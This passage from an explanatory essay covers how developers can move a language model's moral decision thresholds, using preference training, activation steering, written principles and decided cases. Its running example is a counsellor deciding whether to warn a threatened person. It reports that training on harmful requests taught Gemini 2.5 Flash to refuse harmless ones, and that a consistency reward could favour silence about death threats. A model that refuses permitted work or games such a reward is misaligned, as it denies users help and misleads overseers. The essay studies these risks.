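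Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on ordinary data when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and He (2022) suggested that this is because training on edited pairs helps a model learn the features that editors happened to change, but can keep it from learning other useful features. Similarly, training on moral pairs that vary only the severity of a threat might lead a model to neglect how likely the threat is.

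Suppose the map of the counsellor's case shows a missing flip. The model recommends a warning in 98 percent of runs (an illustrative rate) both when the client threatens to kill someone and when the threat comes from his novel. Both prompts in the training pair begin with a client who says, "I will kill her on Friday."

| Part of the record | Real threat | Line from a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence that differs | He is describing a plan he made last week. | He is quoting a novel he began last week. |
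| Preferred answer | Warn her, because she is in danger. | Do not warn anyone, because nobody is in danger. |
| Rejected answer | Do not warn her, because the session is confidential. | Warn her, because she is in danger. |

A model could pass this pair by reacting to the word "novel". The developer can prevent that with two more prompts. In one, the client describes a plan he made after finishing his novel, and the preferred answer is to warn. In the other, he is rehearsing a part in a play, and the preferred answer is not to warn.

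Direct preference optimisation, the method Irpan and colleagues used for preference training, can learn from such records. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss for one record is

−ln σ(β × shift), where σ is the S-shaped function in Huang's formula

Here "shift" is how far the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since training began, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. In the novel case, if these are the only two answers, the preferred one starts at 2 percent, or −3.9 in log-odds. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 as the log-odds rise by 3.9, but the two verdicts are then only equally likely. The loss can therefore fall without the verdict flipping, so the developer has to run the prompts again to check.

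The evidence on preference training is mixed. Of the methods Irpan and colleagues tried for making models resist wrong suggestions, it worked best on their smallest model and worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gupta and colleagues cite more promising work in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion and when to resist it. No one appears to have tested it on pairs of moral dilemmas like the one above.

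### Steering the model's activations

A developer can also change a model's verdicts without retraining it. Sauter and Schirmer tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the three kinds of context in their dataset. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the model's activations, meaning a set of numbers that they could add to the activations or subtract from them:

1. They ran a dilemma with and without the added context and recorded the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt.
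2. They subtracted one set from the other, which cancels most of what the two prompts share.
3. They averaged these differences over 106 pairs of prompts. Pairs in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely counted in proportion to the increase, and the rest counted for nothing.
4. When the model read a new dilemma, they added the average multiplied by a chosen strength, then rescaled the activations to their original overall size.

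Sauter and Schirmer intended a negative strength to reduce sensitivity to context and a positive one to increase it. The table shows the effect on 32 dilemmas that they had kept out of the averaging. A shift is the change in the rate of rule-breaking, in percentage points, between the unsteered base case and the version with context. The shifts come from the straight lines they fitted to their results.

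| Added context | Shift with no steering | Shift at strength −5 | Shift at strength +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.9 | −2.1 | 19.9 |
| Suffering | 2.4 | −10.6 | 15.4 |
| Relationships | 5.8 | −2.7 | 14.3 |

Steering could either roughly double the effect of consequences or remove it. For suffering, the lowest setting overshot, making the model less willing to break a rule to relieve suffering than it had been with no description of the suffering. Scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics fell by one to three percentage points.

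Sauter and Schirmer conclude that they can control a model's sensitivity to context, but their control test suggests that the steering direction may instead control how willing the model is to break rules in general. In the table, they steered only the versions with context. When they steered the base cases instead, rule-breaking rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of strength, compared with 2.2, 2.6 and 1.7 points in the versions with context. Steering every prompt by the same amount would therefore move both rates together and hardly change the gap between them. On a boundary map, that would move the threshold without making the model any more or less responsive to the facts.

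Instructions in the system message were a simpler alternative to steering. They reduced the effect of consequences more, but steering was stronger in the other five comparisons, and its strength is easier to adjust. The experiment used one small model, so larger models may respond differently.

### Written principles or decided cases

If a threshold is in the wrong place, the guidance behind it may be too vague. For example, an instruction to warn about "serious harm" doesn't specify whether broken bones count. The developer can define the term or supply examples that people have already judged.

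Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models, relies on written principles. In the older method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on their preferences. In Constitutional AI, as Caputo explains, a second model compares the answers by judging them against the principles. To change the policy, the developer edits the principles instead of collecting thousands of new ratings.

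Written principles still need interpretation. Anthropic's researchers found that a single instruction to do what is good for humanity worked surprisingly well, although more specific principles gave them better control. They also saw it as a serious weakness that the model fills in the general instruction's meaning from its training data. Caputo argues that every principle has this problem to some degree, because nobody can foresee every case it will have to cover.

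Stress tests can find cases that guidance doesn't settle. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles. The models gave substantially different responses in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement tended to point to a contradiction or an ambiguity in the developers' published specifications. A boundary map could then show which facts change the verdict in such a scenario.

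Decided cases are the main alternative. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a method in which a program retrieves the 15 decided cases whose text is most similar to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or not applicable, and the decisions in the precedents determine the outcome.

The study compared Case Law Grounding with written guidelines in five groups. Three were Reddit communities deciding whether to remove comments, and two were groups of people rating how toxic posts were. In four of the five, Case Law Grounding matched the group's decisions significantly more often than the guidelines did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people applied the method and 21 to 33 points when language models did.

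In those four groups, the precedents helped only when they were binding. Participants also gave their own decisions after reading the same cases, and these were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In the fifth group, which consisted of moderators' decisions on a forum about personal conflicts, cases helped only when participants could depart from them.

The comparison gave cases an advantage, because the precedents and the correct answers came from the same records, so the precedents could convey unwritten habits that the guidelines left out. Chen and Zhang also used the cases in prompts and did not train a model on them, and deciding whether to delete a comment is very different from deciding whether to break a confidence. Retrieval by similar text would be risky in the counsellor's case, because a real death threat and a line from a novel can share almost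 every word. The method would depend on the model's ability to tell which precedents apply.

Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. People would choose or write principles and then decide sample cases to show how they interpret those principles. If people who started from different principles reached the same decision, that decision would become a fixed point for the model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, because people can agree on a verdict for different reasons. When Caputo drafted the essay in 2024, nobody had used the cases from Case Repositories to train a model.

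A boundary map could help choose the sample cases. A decision to warn about broken bones also settles, a fortiori, every case that differs only in having a worse injury. A decision to warn about a death threat settles almost no other cases, so the cases near the threshold are the most useful to decide. Caputo suggests letting the similarities between cases emerge as a model generates new examples, rather than having experts define them in advance. This could reveal dimensions that a tester has missed, but without stated dimensions it would be hard to tell which other cases a decision settles.

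### Training for a contested region

Careful guidance won't settle every case. If informed people still disagree about the case involving broken bones, a developer can train the model to say so, give the main reasons on each side and suggest that the counsellor consult a supervisor that day.

The training set should also show where presenting both views stops being appropriate. At level 3, the preferred answer presents both views, and the rejected one claims that the case is easy. At level 1 (a bruise) and level 5 (death), the preferred answer commits to a verdict, and the rejected one hedges. Without these contrasts, the model might learn to hedge about death threats. Caution can spread easily, as it did when training on harmful requests taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmless ones.

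Refusing to discuss moral dilemmas is a poor substitute. Sauter and Schirmer point out that users can get around refusals by rephrasing, and that models which assist with decisions need to handle moral questions. They also consider letting each user supply a policy for the model to follow. They think this could work for institutions with fixed protocols, but not for individuals, who can't be expected to write out a moral framework before asking for advice.

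### How training on a map could go wrong

Libert and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for scoring well on the consistency measures could learn rigid rule-following with a list of exceptions. A developer might still be tempted to use the measures this way.

In the running example, a reward based on the overall score would favour a model that keeps silent even about death threats, unless everyone involved wants a warning. That model scores 1. A model with the illustrative warn rates scores 0.87 if its verdicts differ between wordings at level 3, as in the earlier stability calculation, and it always picks the option that everyone favours when there is one. Its scores are 0.88 for stability, 0.64 for decisiveness and 1 on the other two measures. Nobody has tested whether training on this reward would push models towards silence.

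Training can also apply one group's ethical boundary to everyone. In an experiment with about 1,000 members of the public, Anthropic built a set of principles from the statements that most participants supported. Caputo objects that the resulting model would apply the majority's principles even to users who reject them. Using decided cases instead of principles has the same problem, since Case Law Grounding reproduces the past decisions of whichever group supplied them.

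Caputo's answer draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should generally respect majority opinion but give it less weight when serious rights are at stake. A model could have similar higher-order principles for settling conflicts between its other principles. Caputo also raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI they use. That seems reasonable for decisions that affect only the user. But it would also let the counsellor choose how much danger someone else must face before being warned, so the threshold for a warning needs a justification that the person in danger could accept too.

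### A test with held-out dimensions

A new map of the same cases will probably look better after training, but the model may have learned only those cases. Researchers can check this by training on cases that vary along one dimension and testing on cases that vary along dimensions held fixed during training.

Suppose the developer wants the counsellor's model to warn from broken bones upwards, which means moving the threshold on severity from 3.07 to about 2.5. The experiment could run as follows:

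1. Map the original model on severity, the client's likelihood of acting, the listener's profession and several wordings.
2. Train one copy of the model to warn from level 3 upwards. The training prompts vary only the severity, and always describe a counsellor and a 60 percent chance that the client will act.
3. Train a second copy on the same prompts to keep silent until level 5.
4. Write down what each explanation predicts, then test both copies on new wordings, professions and likelihoods.

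The second copy is needed because any further training can change a model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on its own answers to ordinary questions, with no hints in the prompts, and got two thirds of the improvement that BCT produced. If both copies of the counsellor's model changed in the same direction, their opposite targets could not be the cause.

The table gives illustrative predictions for the copy trained to warn earlier. With a threshold of 2.5 and the same curve width of 0.46, the warn rate for broken bones would be 75 percent. The figure for a 1 percent chance assumes the same rise in log-odds.

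| Test | Before training | The boundary moved | The model learned only the trained cases | The model learned to react to "broken bones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | 45% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The same injury in other words | 45% | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| "Broken bones", with a physiotherapist | 45% | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| "Broken bones", with a 1 percent chance that the client acts | 3% | 10% | 3% | 75% |

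Repeating the training cases would measure only the first row, which can't distinguish the three explanations. The last row is the most informative because it varies a held-out dimension. If the model's assessment of the injury has changed, its verdict should still depend on whether the client is likely to inflict it.

Real results will probably fall between these columns, so the developer should report how much of the change transferred. If the threshold falls by 0.57 levels in the trained cases and by 0.14 in cases with other professions, about a quarter of the change has transferred. Estimating this fraction well takes many new cases, because rerunning the same few shows only how the model handles those few.

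Gupta and colleagues' results give some reason to expect partial transfer, since their methods worked less well on new types of hint than on the trained type. Only 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched their predictions, which shows why the developer should write the predictions down first. The developer will also need to repeat the map after any later training, because all of Gupta and colleagues' models became more likely to follow wrong hints again after a little further training on ordinary instructions.
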